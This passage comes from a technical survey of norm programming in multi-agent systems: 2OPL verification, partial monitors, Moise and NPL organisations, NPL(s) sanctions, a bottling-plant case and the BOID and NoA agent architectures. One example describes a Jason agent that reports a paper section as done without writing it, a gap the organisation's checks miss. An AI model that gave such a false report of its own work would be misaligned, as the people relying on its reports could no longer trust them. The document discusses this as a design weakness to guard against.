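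Some norms, however, apply across segments. Testerink discusses an earlier proposal that assigns norms to separate places, with the example of a factory where people may work longer shifts in quiet rooms than in noisy ones. If each room has its own norms, no norm covers a worker who splits the day between a quiet room and a noisy one. In Testerink's language, norms can span several parts of the environment.

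Suppose an accident happens at the start of segment B, and the traffic comes from segment A. The signs on both segments switch to a lower speed limit. When a car passes one of these signs, the norm creates an obligation for that car to slow down. The obligation needs a deadline, since no car can slow down instantly, and the next sign would be a natural choice. Norms can also expire, which removes the obligation without any consequences, and they can specify rewards for compliance. As in 2OPL, norms concern states rather than actions, so a norm can require a low speed near a traffic jam without requiring the driver to brake.

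Testerink leaves out regimentation. Interpreters usually implement it by reversing a forbidden action or by first trying the action on a copy of the environment. Neither works for a car that is already speeding, and checking all the norms after every action would take too much computation. The organisation only observes the cars on a road, whereas it determines the effect of each action at the simulated station.

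### Proving properties of a norm program

Since the transition rule is mathematically exact, a designer can prove what a set of norms will do before running it. Dastani and colleagues use a form of propositional dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about programs. In this logic, [*a*]φ means that φ holds after every possible execution of *a*, and ⟨*a*⟩φ means that it holds after at least one. They state three properties of the station program:

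- A passenger who enters without a ticket commits a violation and gets a fine.
- A passenger who first buys a ticket if necessary can enter without getting a fine.
- A passenger without a ticket can't enter and then board.

The formula for the third is

`-at_platform` ∧ `-in_train` ∧ `-ticket` → [`enter`; `embark`] ⊥

The symbol ⊥ stands for a statement that is always false, which can hold after every execution only if there are no executions. The formula therefore means that the sequence is impossible. Dastani and colleagues prove it by tracking the facts through the program. Entering puts the passenger on the platform and doesn't affect the ticket. Boarding would then put the passenger in the train, still without a ticket. The second counts-as rule derives `viol⊥` from this, and by an axiom of the logic, `viol⊥` implies ⊥.

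The second property also needs the premise that the passenger has no fine at the start, which the published formula omits. Otherwise, someone with an old fine could buy a ticket, enter lawfully and still have a fine on record.

For verification, Dastani and colleagues represent each agent as a sequence of actions and consider every way in which the agents' actions could alternate. This fits poorly with the idea that the designer can't see the agents' code. However, the logic also has operators for choice (∪) and repetition (\*), which make it possible to cover any behaviour. For a single passenger, the designer could prove

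[(`enter` ∪ `buy_ticket` ∪ `embark`)\*] ¬(`in_train` ∧ `-ticket`)

So no sequence of the three actions gets the passenger onto the train without a ticket, whatever `PassProg` contains.

Aştefănoaei and colleagues automated such checks for specific agents. They translated the language into Maude, in which programs consist of rules that rewrite one state into another. Maude comes with a model checker, which searches the possible runs of a system for one that breaks a given property. Their test passenger has a fixed plan to enter and then board without buying a ticket.

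When the rule against boarding without a ticket was left out, the model checker found a run in which the passenger boarded without one. With the rule in place, it confirmed that nobody is ever in the train without a ticket, as the norm program's designer intended. But the system also reached a deadlock that left the passenger on the platform, because boarding was the only step left in the passenger's plan and the organisation blocked it. An agent therefore has to be able to change its plan when an action is blocked.

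The model checker also confirmed that a passenger on the platform without a ticket eventually pays a fee. But as printed, the formula applies only to the initial state, before the passenger has entered, so it would be true even if the program had no fines. Adding "always" at the front would make it cover every state. The program should still pass, because the organisation imposes the fee in the same step as the passenger enters.

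### How hard verification is

More expressive norms and properties generally make verification harder. Alechina, Dastani and Logan's survey gives results for several temporal logics. Checking a property in computation tree logic (CTL), which describes branching futures, takes time proportional to the size of the system multiplied by the length of the formula. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Aştefănoaei and colleagues used in Maude, describes one run at a time. Checking an LTL property is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The standard method takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the formula but linearly with the size of the system.

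Formulas are usually short, so the size of the system tends to be the bigger problem. Each extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. Not counting the fine, the station has three such facts for each passenger, so there are at most eight combinations for one passenger and up to about a billion for ten.

A designer may also want to know whether the system meets some objective once the norms are in force. For conditional norms with deadlines, this problem is PSPACE-complete too, even if the objective refers to sanctions. For example, the designer can ask whether a group of agents could bring about some undesirable state while incurring at most one fine.

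The survey also covers monitoring at run time, where the organisation checks only what has happened so far. The usual construction for an arbitrary LTL norm can produce a monitor whose size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, whereas a conditional norm with a deadline needs only a single yes-or-no flag. Designers therefore have good reason to use conditional norms when these can express what they want.

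In these models, a norm that makes violations impossible removes possible runs from the system, while a norm with a sanction only attaches the sanction to certain runs. The designer can therefore prove that a fine follows a violation, but not that the fine will discourage anyone.

### Does enforcement preserve autonomy?

Dastani and colleagues defend enforcement by arguing that agents are more flexible and autonomous when they are free to break norms. A passenger who arrives a minute before the train leaves can go straight to the platform and accept the fine, whereas a gate would prevent this. Enforcement also has a practical advantage in their station example, because checking everyone at the entrance would create queues.

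However, the station program gives passengers no reason to care about the fine. None of the actions depends on `fined10`, so a fined passenger can do everything that other passengers can. The basic language also doesn't assume that agents know about norms or can reason about them. The passenger program from the first section that never buys a ticket would walk onto the platform, incur the fine and carry on as before. It has more options than it would behind a gate, but it doesn't weigh the fine against missing the train.

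The designer could give the fine some force by adding a counts-as rule that blocks boarding while it is unpaid:

```
{in_train, fined10} => {viol⊥}
```

The program would also need an action for paying, which removes the fine. A passenger who entered without a ticket would then have to buy one and pay the fine before boarding. This affects every agent, including those that have no information about norms, because an agent can't board until it has paid. A fine that doesn't block an action makes no difference to the behaviour of an agent that can't take sanctions into account.

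A fine can still influence the person behind the agent. In Testerink's road network, the organisation sends it to the car's owner, who may reprogram the car or drive it differently. Without such a person, a fine can only change behaviour if the agent itself is norm-aware, like those written in N-2APL. The case for enforcement is much stronger with norm-aware agents, because they can use the freedom it leaves them. 2OPL can regulate them, but it does not make an agent norm-aware.

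Enforcement in the basic language also requires as much surveillance as regimentation does. The organisation has to observe every external action and determine its effects before it can add a fine in the same step, and with that information it could have blocked the action instead. Tinnemeier and colleagues acknowledge this in their title and describe the organisation as a "Big Brother" that monitors and punishes agents. They also note that enforcement is especially useful when the organisation can't determine what an action will do. Letting agents violate norms may then be the only option, whatever its merits for autonomy.

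### Norms that a monitor can only partly check

Assuming that the organisation observes everything is reasonable for a simulated station, where the environment is part of the program, but much less so elsewhere. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) gives the example of a university that requires lecturers to return feedback to students by a deadline. Software can't easily check whether the feedback is good, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text. The organisation can enforce this weaker norm instead.

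Alechina and colleagues describe a monitor by the yes-or-no queries it can evaluate in a state. The monitor can't distinguish two states that give the same answers to all of these queries, or two runs whose states match in this way at every step. It reports a violation if every run that looks the same as the observed one violates the norm, and compliance if none of them do. Otherwise the result is undefined.

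In the main example, a car passes positions 1, 2 and 3 on a ring road where the limit is 60 mph. At position 2, its speed is 60, 70 or 80 mph. The camera can detect only whether the car is going faster than 70. It therefore detects a violation at 80, but it cannot distinguish 70 from 60, and the result for both is undefined.

The organisation could buy a better camera, but this may be expensive or impossible. Alechina and colleagues propose changing the norm to one that the monitor can check with certainty, and provide an algorithm that finds the version with the fewest undetected violations. For this camera, the natural choice is to prohibit only 80. A norm that also covered every driver the camera can't confirm was within the limit would catch all the speeding drivers, but it would also punish drivers who kept to the limit.

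On a long motorway, the choice of cameras determines which norm the organisation can enforce. It can use a few accurate cameras and prohibit speeding near them, or cover more of the road with many cheap ones, in which case it has to enforce a limit set at a speed they can reliably detect.

This method handles monitors with a limited view, but not monitors that make errors. In their survey of norm monitoring, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith note that some researchers allow for errors, while others assume that monitors are accurate but have a limited view. The ring-road camera is of the second kind. If it sometimes misread 60 as 80, the organisation would fine innocent drivers under the new norm too.

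Alechina and colleagues want norm-aware agents to know which norms are actually in force, so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. They also want designers to check whether the enforceable norm is close enough to the one they intended. These aims can conflict. A driver who knows only the official limit may slow down to 60 to be safe. Once drivers learn that the organisation can punish only those above 70, the fine gives them no reason to drive slower than 70.

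## NPL and Moise: obligations that an organisation issues to its members

A 2OPL organisation responds to what agents do but never assigns tasks to particular agents. Many organisations mainly need their members to get work done, and Moise, an organisation model for multi-agent systems, is designed for this. Its platform gives individual agents obligations with deadlines, for example to write a chapter by Friday. Sanctioning a violation is also a task that an agent is obliged to do.

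### Roles, missions and norms

Hübner (2013), in *Moise specifications*, uses the example of agents who write a paper together. The specification has three parts.

The structural part defines roles and groups. Here it defines one group, with exactly one editor and one to five writers. An agent that takes a role accepts its duties and rights.

The functional part breaks the overall goal into a tree of subgoals, called a *scheme*. The title comes first, then the abstract, the section titles and the sections. The conclusion and the references come last, and agents can work on them in parallel. Each goal has a time limit, such as seven days for the sections and one hour for the references. The designer groups the goals into *missions*, and an agent that commits to a mission takes on every goal in it:

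- `mMan` (management) covers the title, abstract, section titles and conclusion. It needs exactly one agent.
- `mCol` (collaboration) covers the sections and takes one to five agents.
- `mBib` (bibliography) covers the references and needs exactly one agent.

The normative part connects roles to missions. It includes two further missions with the goals of sanctioning someone (`ms`) and rewarding someone (`mr`).

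| Norm | Condition | Role | Type | Mission | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | none | editor | permission | `mMan` | none |
| n2 | none | writer | obligation | `mCol` | 1 day |
| n3 | none | writer | obligation | `mBib` | 1 day |
| n4 | n2 unfulfilled | editor | obligation | `ms` | 3 hours |
| n5 | n3 fulfilled | editor | obligation | `mr` | 3 hours |
| n6 | an agent misses a goal's deadline | editor | obligation | `ms` | 3 hours |
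| n7 | an agent plays incompatible roles | editor | obligation | `ms` | 30 minutes |
| n8 | a mission has too many agents | editor | obligation | `ms` | 1 hour |

A Moise norm always obliges or permits a role to commit to a mission. Under n4, for example, if a writer doesn't commit to the collaboration mission within a day, the editor has three hours to commit to the sanctioning mission. A 2OPL organisation would itself add a fine to the state.

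This makes the editor the only enforcer, which is awkward when the editor is at fault. Norm n6 applies to any agent that misses a deadline, and the editor is responsible for the title. An editor that delivers the title late therefore has to take on the mission of sanctioning itself.

### Why Moise needs a smaller language underneath

The platform that runs a Moise organisation must track roles, group sizes, missions, goals and deadlines. Programmers usually write such platforms in a general-purpose language like Java, so a researcher who wants to try a different meaning of "commitment" has to rework that code.

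Hübner, Boissier and Bordini (2010), in *A Normative Organisation Programming Language for Organisation Management Infrastructures*, replaced most of the code with a tool that translates the Moise specification into a program in the Normative Programming Language (NPL). The platform runs this program with a small interpreter. They call the NPL programs that describe Moise organisations NOPL, for Normative Organisation Programming Language.

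Designers still write in Moise because it is shorter and more natural than NPL. It is easier to state that a classroom has one professor than to prohibit two agents from playing the professor in the same classroom. The agents also see only the Moise specification and the resulting obligations, not the NPL program. The tool produces a separate program for each type of group and scheme, so the platform can spread the work over several components.

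### One norm and its translation

In Hübner, Boissier and Bordini (2010), in *From Organisation Specification to Normative Programming in Multi-Agent Organisations*, norm n2 becomes the following, with layout and comments added here:

```
norm n2:
    plays(A, writer, Gr)       // A is a writer in group Gr
  & responsible(Gr, S)         // Gr is in charge of scheme S
  & mplayers(mCol, S, V)       // V agents have joined mCol
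  & V < 5                      // so there is still room
  & not mission_accomplished(S, mCol)
 -> obligation(A, n2, committed(A, mCol, S), now + 1 day).
```

The part before the arrow is the norm's activation condition. The Moise norm mentions a role, but an NPL obligation needs a named agent, so the translation looks up every agent that plays the role. The last condition lets an agent finish its mission and leave without immediately having to commit again.

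So far, the writers only have to sign up. The duty to write comes from another norm, which the translator adds to every scheme. It obliges an agent to achieve a goal within the goal's time limit if four conditions hold:

1. The agent has committed to a mission.
2. The mission includes the goal.
3. The scheme is *well formed*, which means that every mission either has an acceptable number of agents or is already complete.
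4. The goals that have to come first are complete.

This norm defines what commitment means in Moise. Hübner and colleagues point out that a designer could easily change the definition. Deleting the third condition from the translation would bind agents even when the scheme has too few of them, and the rest of the platform would not need to change.

The third condition also gives the editor more power than the table of norms shows. The management mission needs exactly one agent, and only the editor may take it, but n1 doesn't require the editor to do so. An editor who declines violates no norm, yet the scheme then never becomes well formed, so the writers are never obliged to write.

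### The life cycle of an obligation

In the current version of NPL, which its developers document on GitHub under the name moise-lang, an obligation has four parts:

```
obligation(who, while, what, deadline)
```

One example is `obligation(bob, in_room(bob), present(paper), 23h00)`, which means that as long as Bob is in the room, he has to present the paper before 23:00. The deadline can also be a condition, such as the room being full.

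A new obligation is *active* and can end in three ways. In the table, *F* stands for the current facts, *t* for the current time and *F* ⊨ *x* for "the facts imply *x*".

| Final state | Condition | Bob's case |
|---|---|---|
| fulfilled | *F* ⊨ *what* and *t* ≤ *deadline* | He presents the paper in time. |
| unfulfilled | *t* > *deadline* | 23:00 passes without a presentation. |
| inactive | *F* ⊭ *while* | He leaves the room before either happens. |

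In the 2010 version, the second part named the norm that produced the obligation, as `n2` does in the translation above, so the obligation lasted only while that norm's activation condition held. The current version lets the designer choose separate conditions for creating an obligation and for keeping it in force, so an obligation can outlast the situation that created it.

The deadline in n2 is one day from "now", so it changes each time the interpreter runs. The interpreter therefore ignores the deadline when it checks whether an obligation already exists. Otherwise, a writer would receive a new obligation on every run.

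The inactive state is useful for n3. Up to five writers may receive an obligation to commit to the bibliography mission, which only one of them can take. Once one commits, the activation condition fails and the others' obligations become inactive without being violated.

For the writer who did commit, the same event satisfies the obligation and removes its basis. Under the formal rules that Hübner and colleagues published in 2010, the obligation could become either fulfilled or inactive. Their interpreter tests for fulfilment first, so the obligation becomes fulfilled. The order matters because n5 rewards the writer only if n3 counts as fulfilled.

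### Permissions, prohibitions and `fail`

The 2010 version of NPL has only two kinds of consequence, `obligation` and `fail`. It needs no permissions, because agents may do anything that no norm rules out. A prohibition can be expressed with either one. Hübner and colleagues give the example of a rule against submitting papers of more than 16 pages. The designer can make such submissions fail, or allow them and oblige the chair to decide whether to accept them. Later versions add separate keywords for permissions and prohibitions.

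Moise has the opposite default. An agent may not take a mission unless some norm permits or obliges one of its roles to do so. The translator therefore adds a norm that regiments this:

```
norm mission_permission:
    committed(A, M, S)         // A has taken mission M
  & not (plays(A, R, _)        // but plays no role R
         & mission_role(M, R)) // that may take M
 -> fail(mission_permission(A, M, S)).
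```

If a writer tries to take the management mission, the platform saves a copy of the organisation's current state, records the commitment and runs the interpreter. The norm above produces a failure, so the platform restores the saved copy and tells the writer that the operation failed. The platform must handle one operation at a time, because restoring the copy would otherwise erase changes that other agents had made in the meantime.

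This method works well for commitments and roles, which exist only in the organisation's records, but it can't regiment a deadline, because restoring old records doesn't bring back the lost time. Yet the program in Hübner's specification contains a `fail` norm for missed deadlines in the scheme that handles sanctions and rewards. Such a norm could at most block later operations.

Designers can switch between regimentation and enforcement in Moise much as they can in 2OPL. By default, a `fail` norm prevents too many agents from joining a mission. If the specification includes a norm such as n8, an extra agent can join, and the editor has to respond.

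But this choice can have side effects. Suppose a second writer joins the bibliography mission, which needs exactly one agent. Because the example includes n8, the commitment stands and the editor has an hour to take on the sanctioning mission, but the scheme is no longer well formed. Under the rules of the printed program, the general norm about goals then stops applying and every obligation it produced becomes inactive, so nobody has to write anything. The second writer can't fix this by leaving, because another `fail` norm prevents agents from leaving unfinished missions. The obligations return only when the references are complete, near the end of the project. The writers can still do the work voluntarily, but keeping the default and blocking the second writer would be safer.

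### How obligations reach a Jason agent

According to its project page, Moise is part of JaCaMo, a platform in which programmers write the agents in Jason, the organisation in Moise and the shared environment in CArtAgO. A CArtAgO environment consists of *artifacts*, objects that agents can observe and operate.

JaCaMo gives each running group and scheme its own artifact, which contains an NPL interpreter. The artifact for the paper-writing scheme has operations for committing to a mission and reporting that a goal is complete. It also displays the current obligations. An agent that observes the artifact receives each new obligation as a belief, which can trigger a plan.

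Here is an invented example of a writer's plans. A plus sign without an exclamation mark means that the agent has gained a belief, and an underscore matches anything.

```
+obligation(Me, _, committed(Me,M,S), _) : my_name(Me)
    <- commit_to_mission(M,S).

+obligation(Me, _, achieved(S,G,Me), _) : my_name(Me)
    <- !G;
       report_achieved(G,S).
```

The first rule makes the agent accept any mission the organisation assigns. The second makes it adopt the required goal, pursue that goal with its other plans and then report success.

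This writer agent obeys every obligation only because its programmer wrote the rules that way. Another programmer could add the context `not busy` to the first rule, so that the agent ignores new missions while it has other work. If both rules were left out, the obligation would remain in the agent's beliefs without triggering anything until its deadline passed. The organisation cannot distinguish a deliberate refusal from a missing plan. An agent needs additional machinery, such as N-2APL provides, to weigh an obligation against its own goals.

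The second rule also exposes a weakness in how the organisation detects violations. If the line `!G;` is missing, the agent reports the section as finished without writing it. The `fail` norms in the generated program check that the agent has committed to the relevant mission and that the goal's turn has come, but not that the section exists. The organisation has complete information about roles and commitments because it creates them, but it relies on the agent's report that the work is done unless the designer connects it to another source of facts. Electronic institutions have the same problem when a seller reports having shipped a car.

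### NPL(s): sanctions as separate rules

In the paper-writing example, the specification obliges the editor to achieve a goal called `sanction` but doesn't define the sanction. The program Hübner prints contains no translations of n4 and n5, so a writer who never commits faces no consequence.

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) introduces NPL(s), an extension of NPL with separate rules for sanctions. The paper also puts the interpreter inside individual agents so that they can enforce norms on one another.

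They argue that a central authority becomes impractical in a large distributed system, and that it usually prevents violations outright, which limits autonomy. The second point is weak, because 2OPL and the rule language for electronic institutions both let a central organisation tolerate violations and punish them. The first is stronger, although designers can also divide up an organisation, as Testerink did for roads and as Moise does with its artifacts. The best reason to involve the agents is probably that the right response to a violation can depend on its context, which a nearby agent may know when a distant authority doesn't. Yan and colleagues want sanctions to depend on this context as well as on whether a violation occurred.

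In NPL(s), a norm can name sanction rules for each of the three final states of its obligation. A rule can therefore reward compliance as well as punish a violation. The following example is theirs, with minor changes of notation and new comments:

```
// Alice has a task if v exceeds 5
norm n1: v(N) & N > 5
    -> obligation(alice, true, b(0), 3 seconds)
       if unfulfilled: sr1(alice, N).

// Bob collects the fines
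norm n2: sanction(Who, fine(Sum)) & extra(Factor)
    -> obligation(bob, true, apply_fine(Who, Sum*Factor), 2 seconds)
       if unfulfilled: sr2.

// no fines during an emergency
sanction-rule sr1(Who, Sum): not emergency(Who)
    -> sanction(Who, fine(Sum)).

// what happens if Bob does nothing
sanction-rule sr2
    -> sanction(bob, remove_from_systems).
```

Both obligations have `true` as their second part, so neither can lapse. Suppose the facts include `extra(10)`, and there is no emergency:

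1. The fact `v(20)` arrives. Since 20 is more than 5, norm n1 obliges Alice to bring about `b(0)` within three seconds.
2. Alice misses the deadline. Her obligation becomes unfulfilled, and the interpreter evaluates `sr1` for Alice with the value 20.
3. The rule adds the fact `sanction(alice, fine(20))`.
4. This fact and `extra(10)` together activate norm n2. It multiplies 20 by 10 and obliges Bob to collect 200 from Alice within two seconds.
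5. If Bob collects the money in time, the matter ends there. If he doesn't, `sr2` adds a sanction that calls for his removal.

Because the sanction rules are separate, other norms can reuse `sr1` with different agents and amounts, and the emergency exemption only has to be written once. In N-2APL, by contrast, each sanction belongs to a particular norm.

The interpreter only produces facts, so Alice loses no money until something acts on them. Yan and colleagues mention three possibilities: an agent can carry out the sanction, the environment can apply it automatically, as with fines for running a red light, or the sanction can trigger another norm, as it triggers n2 here. If the designer forgot to supply a value for `extra`, n2 would never apply, and the fine would stay on record with nobody obliged to collect it. The multiplication can also mislead an agent that consults the recorded sanctions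 to find out what a violation costs, because the recorded fine is 20 but Bob has to collect 200.

The example also raises the question of who enforces norms against the enforcers. Bob acts against Alice, and `sr2` provides for Bob's removal. The designer could oblige a third agent to remove him, but that agent might also fail to act. Yan and colleagues avoid needing a third agent by assuming that the environment can remove Bob. Any arrangement in which agents enforce norms must similarly rely ultimately on either an automatic mechanism or an agent that the designer trusts.

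### The norm engine inside the agent

Yan and colleagues built their architecture on JaCaMo's agents. Each agent can have its own norm program and a record of past sanctions and how well they worked. The NPL(s) engine combines the norm program with the agent's beliefs, works out the state of each obligation, and adds the resulting obligations and sanctions to those beliefs. These new beliefs trigger plans, as in any Jason agent.

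The architecture divides enforcement into five capabilities, and an agent needs only those relevant to its job:

- The Detector notices actions that the norms regulate. The engine itself does this.
- The Evaluator decides whether an action violates a norm and which sanctions to apply.
- The Executor applies them.
- The Controller checks whether past sanctions had the intended effect.
- The Legislator revises the norms and sanctions.

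In a Moise organisation, one artifact records the state of each obligation for everybody. NPL(s) instead puts the engine inside the agent, where it works from that agent's beliefs, so two agents with different information can disagree about whether the same act is a violation. The architecture has no procedure for settling such a disagreement. If Alice believes she is in an emergency and the agent that evaluates her conduct doesn't, she will get a fine that, according to her own beliefs, doesn't apply.

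### The myJoghurt bottling plant

Yan and colleagues applied NPL(s) to myJoghurt, a laboratory plant that fills bottles with liquids such as yogurt and milk. A *plant agent* receives the orders and assigns them to *unit agents*, each of which controls a filling station. A *valve agent* estimates how fast the liquid will flow and controls the valve accordingly. Its estimates can be wrong because liquids differ and residue gradually clogs the valve. The bottle then contains too much or too little liquid.

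The norms require each bottle to contain the right liquid, in an amount within a set tolerance. After each bottle, the unit agent updates its *image* of the valve agent, which is an assessment based on direct experience. It also takes account of how often violations have occurred. There are five sanctions:

| Sanction | Applied by | Target | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the estimated flow rate | unit agent | valve agent | image below a threshold |
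| Start the valve's self-cleaning | unit agent | valve agent | three violations in a row |
| Adjust the unit agent's image | plant agent | unit agent | image below a threshold |
| Stop giving the unit agent orders | plant agent | unit agent | five violations in a row |
| Call for manual repair of the station | plant agent | unit agent | five violations in a row |

The plant agent carries out the third and fourth sanctions by changing its own records, while the fifth goes to a human operator. Since the fourth and fifth have the same trigger, the operator may repair a station to which the plant agent no longer sends orders. Yan and colleagues describe the exclusion as permanent, so a designer would need another rule to bring the repaired station back into use.

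Most of these measures look more like maintenance than punishment. The valve agent doesn't choose to underfill bottles, so there is nothing to deter, but recalibrating it corrects the cause of the error. Unlike a fine, this works even on an agent that can't weigh sanctions, provided that the valve agent changes its estimate when the unit agent tells it to. Yan and colleagues assume that agents carry out the chosen sanctions, though they acknowledge that an agent might instead decide whether to do so. The designer therefore replaces the assumption that agents obey the norm with the assumption that they obey the sanction.

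The case is also a limited test of sanctioning by peers, because the agents form a chain of supervisors. The plant agent sanctions unit agents and a unit agent sanctions its valve agent, but no agent can sanction one above it. This arrangement is still less centralised than a single organisation, because a unit agent can respond to a badly filled bottle without involving the plant agent.

The norm that leads to the first two sanctions obliges the unit agent to update its assessment after each bottle. If the bottle is wrong and the valve agent's image falls below the threshold, this obligation becomes unfulfilled, but the sanction goes to the valve agent. Someone who read only the obligation records would wrongly conclude that the unit agent was at fault.

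The case shows that the approach is feasible, because Yan and colleagues implemented the agents, norms and sanctions in JaCaMo and published the code. They report no performance measurements, such as how accurately the system fills bottles with and without sanctions or how it compares with a central organisation. They left experiments on the real plant to future work. They also left out the Controller and the Legislator, so no agent checks whether cleaning a valve or adjusting an estimate reduced the errors.

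The group has since concentrated on systems that can change their own regulation. Yan (2025), in a paper on her doctoral research, describes the aim as governing agents under changing conditions without limiting their autonomy. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (June 2025) presented a model of such changes, with a prototype, in *A Regulation Adaptation Model for Multi-Agent Systems*. Their March 2026 paper, *A Normative Model to Adapt the Regulation Management of Multi-Agent Systems*, extends the idea from the regulations to how a system manages them.

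## BOID, NoA, Normative AgentSpeak(L) and Nu-BDI: norms that select an agent's plans

A Jason agent in a Moise organisation receives its obligations as beliefs and responds to them using plans that its programmer wrote by hand. BOID, NoA, Normative AgentSpeak(L) and Nu-BDI build the response into the agent's reasoning, so a norm can change which goals or plans the agent chooses without a new plan rule for every case. They leave the agent different amounts of choice. A BOID agent follows a priority order fixed by its designer, whereas a Nu-BDI agent compares its options and may pick one that violates a norm.

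Such agents are also easier to reuse. *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of electronic marketplaces with different rules on how quickly traders must pay. An agent could trade in all of them with the same plans, because only the norms would change.

### BOID: a fixed order of priority

Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, added obligations to the three attitudes of the BDI model. The letters stand for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each of the four is a set of if-then rules, and the agent's main problem is that their conclusions can contradict one another. In one example, a researcher intends to go to a conference and would like to stay in a luxury hotel, but has an obligation not to stay in one when going to the conference:

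```
I:  true       -> conference
O:  conference -> not luxury_hotel
D:  true       -> luxury_hotel
```

The agent starts from its observations and builds a set of conclusions, called an *extension*. At each step, it applies the highest-priority rule whose condition is already in the set and whose conclusion would add something new without contradicting the set. It stops when no such rule is left. A planner then works out how to achieve the result.

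The order of the letters gives the priorities. A BIOD agent considers beliefs first, then intentions, obligations and desires. Here it concludes that it will go to the conference, and then that it will not stay in the luxury hotel. Its desire to stay there contradicts this conclusion, so the agent ignores it. A BIDO agent has the same rules but considers desires before obligations. It also concludes that it will go to the conference, but then it adopts the luxury hotel and ignores the conflicting obligation. Broersen and colleagues call the BIOD agent *social* and the BIDO agent *selfish*.

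Broersen and colleagues consider only six of the 24 possible orders of the four letters in BOID, those that begin with beliefs. An agent that put its desires first would be prone to wishful thinking. For instance, it might want a long holiday and conclude that it was going on one, despite believing that it couldn't get time off work.

The names of the agent types can be misleading. BODI agents also count as social, because their obligations come before their desires. But the obligation about the hotel applies only once the agent has concluded that it is going to the conference, and a BODI agent considers its intentions last. It therefore chooses the luxury hotel before the obligation can take effect, and ends up in the same hotel as the selfish agent. This problem arises with only three rules. Meneguzzi and colleagues say that designers struggle to understand how complex sets of BOID rules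 interact, and give this as one reason why few practical systems use BOID.

A BOID agent can also violate an obligation because it has already made other plans. If it intends to go to a conference on the weekend when it is obliged to visit its mother-in-law, it goes to the conference. Whether it violates an obligation depends on the priority order, and it never considers how much is at stake. Yan and colleagues are right that the agent has little choice, but they go too far in classifying BOID as a form of regimentation on the grounds that socially responsible agents always choose actions that fulfil their obligations.

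Designers can leave part of the order open, so that the agent constructs several extensions, each with all its consequences, before it selects one. This helps when a violation creates further duties. Suppose Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris, and has to tell Bob if he doesn't intend to do Bob's task. Bob's task may be trivial, but failing to tell him would make Al look unreliable. An agent that compared only the two promises would miss this. Broersen and colleagues list six ways to select an extension, including at random, but say that all of them have drawbacks and leave the choice to further research. In *Programming BOID-plan agents deliberating about conflicts among defeasible mental attitudes and plans* (2004), Dastani and van der Torre later defined an abstract language for programming an agent's attitudes and deliberation process.

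A priority order can give the right answer without explaining why it is right. *BOID\** (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) describes an agent that has promised to meet a friend for lunch and sees a drowning child on the way. A designer can get the agent to help the child by giving that obligation a higher priority, but the reason for the priority remains implicit. The paper's revised architecture adds rules that start from a purpose, such as "in order to save a life, you ought to help the child". The agent can then compare saving a life with keeping a promise, but it still needs a way to rank the two purposes.

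### Filtering out forbidden plans

BOID selects which goals to pass to a planner. The other three designs use plans the programmer has already written, as AgentSpeak does. In Kollingbaum and Norman's (2003) *NoA* architecture, obligations motivate an agent to achieve a state or perform an action, prohibitions restrict what it does, and permissions allow it to pursue certain activities. They applied it to automated business transactions, where the parties need to trust each other to carry out contracts correctly.

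A NoA plan explicitly lists its effects, so a NoA agent can look for plans that would achieve an obligatory state and check whether any of their other effects are forbidden. The passenger program in the first section has no such list, so an interpreter can't determine from it what `board` brings about.

According to Yan and colleagues, the agent in the first version filters out every action that would violate a norm it has adopted. For example, a passenger who is obliged to attend a meeting in the next town might have two plans, one of which skips buying a ticket. If boarding without a ticket is forbidden, the filter leaves only the plan that includes buying one, which has much the same effect as a ticket gate at the station.

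Normative AgentSpeak(L), which Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck introduced in 2009, changes the plan library while the agent is running. Meneguzzi and colleagues, who include both of them, describe how it works:

1. The agent learns of a norm through its ordinary perceptions.
2. It either ignores the norm or accepts it.
3. If it has accepted a prohibition, the interpreter scans the plan library and suppresses the plans that would violate it.
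4. If it has accepted an obligation, the interpreter adds a plan for fulfilling it when the obligation comes into force.
5. These changes depend on the norm's activation and expiry conditions.

For example, the station might forbid walking to the platform during a storm. A passenger that accepted this norm would lose the plan rule containing `walk_to_platform` when the storm began and get it back afterwards. An obligation to show a ticket to inspectors might add this rule:

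```
+inspection : ticket
    <- show_ticket.
```

The AgentSpeak cycle doesn't need to change, because the interpreter chooses among the current plans as usual. The agent's only choice about a norm is whether to accept it. Once a prohibition is in force, the prohibited plan is no longer among the agent's options, so the agent can't reconsider the prohibition even if a particular train is unusually important.

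Another limitation is that the norms can refer only to a very specific instance of a plan or to all of its instances. Meneguzzi and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle to wide adoption.

### Labels and conflicting norms in NoA

A filter is least useful when norms conflict. *Norm Refinement* (Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues) describes a research laboratory that has to analyse data for a company. Its contract forbids it to disclose the data or to spend money on outside services. It needs one of two online services for the analysis, but the free one requires users to publish their data and the other charges a fee. A filter would exclude both services, and the laboratory would then break its contract by not analysing the data.

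The later version of NoA keeps such options available. *Informed Deliberation during Norm-Governed Practical Reasoning* (2006) explains that the agent labels each candidate action, with cross-references between actions and norms. The agent can then follow its norms or violate them.

Kollingbaum and colleagues define when a plan is consistent with the agent's norms. It must satisfy three conditions:

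- The plan itself is not forbidden.
- None of its effects is a forbidden state.
- None of its effects undoes a state that the agent is obliged to achieve.

The laboratory's contract forbids the disclosure that results from using the free service, though not the use itself, so the plan fails the second condition. An obligation is *strongly consistent* if every plan that would fulfil it is consistent, *weakly consistent* if at least one is, and *inconsistent* if none are, as with the laboratory's obligation to deliver the analysis.

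Kollingbaum and colleagues also distinguish conflicts by how the norms overlap. One norm may cover every action the other covers, or the two may share only some actions. A conflict can also be indirect, as when one norm requires an action and another forbids its effect.

They illustrate the first kind with toy blocks. The action `shift(X,Y,Z)` moves block `X` from `Y` to `Z`, where `X` is `a` or `b`, `Y` is `r` or `s`, and `Z` is `u` or `v`. There are therefore eight possible moves. The agent is obliged to move `a` from `r`, but forbidden to move `a` from anywhere:

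```
obligation:   shift(a, r, Z)
prohibition:  shift(a, Y, Z)
```

Two moves would fulfil the obligation, one to `u` and one to `v`. The prohibition covers both, so the obligation is inconsistent. The parties could change the norms in several ways:

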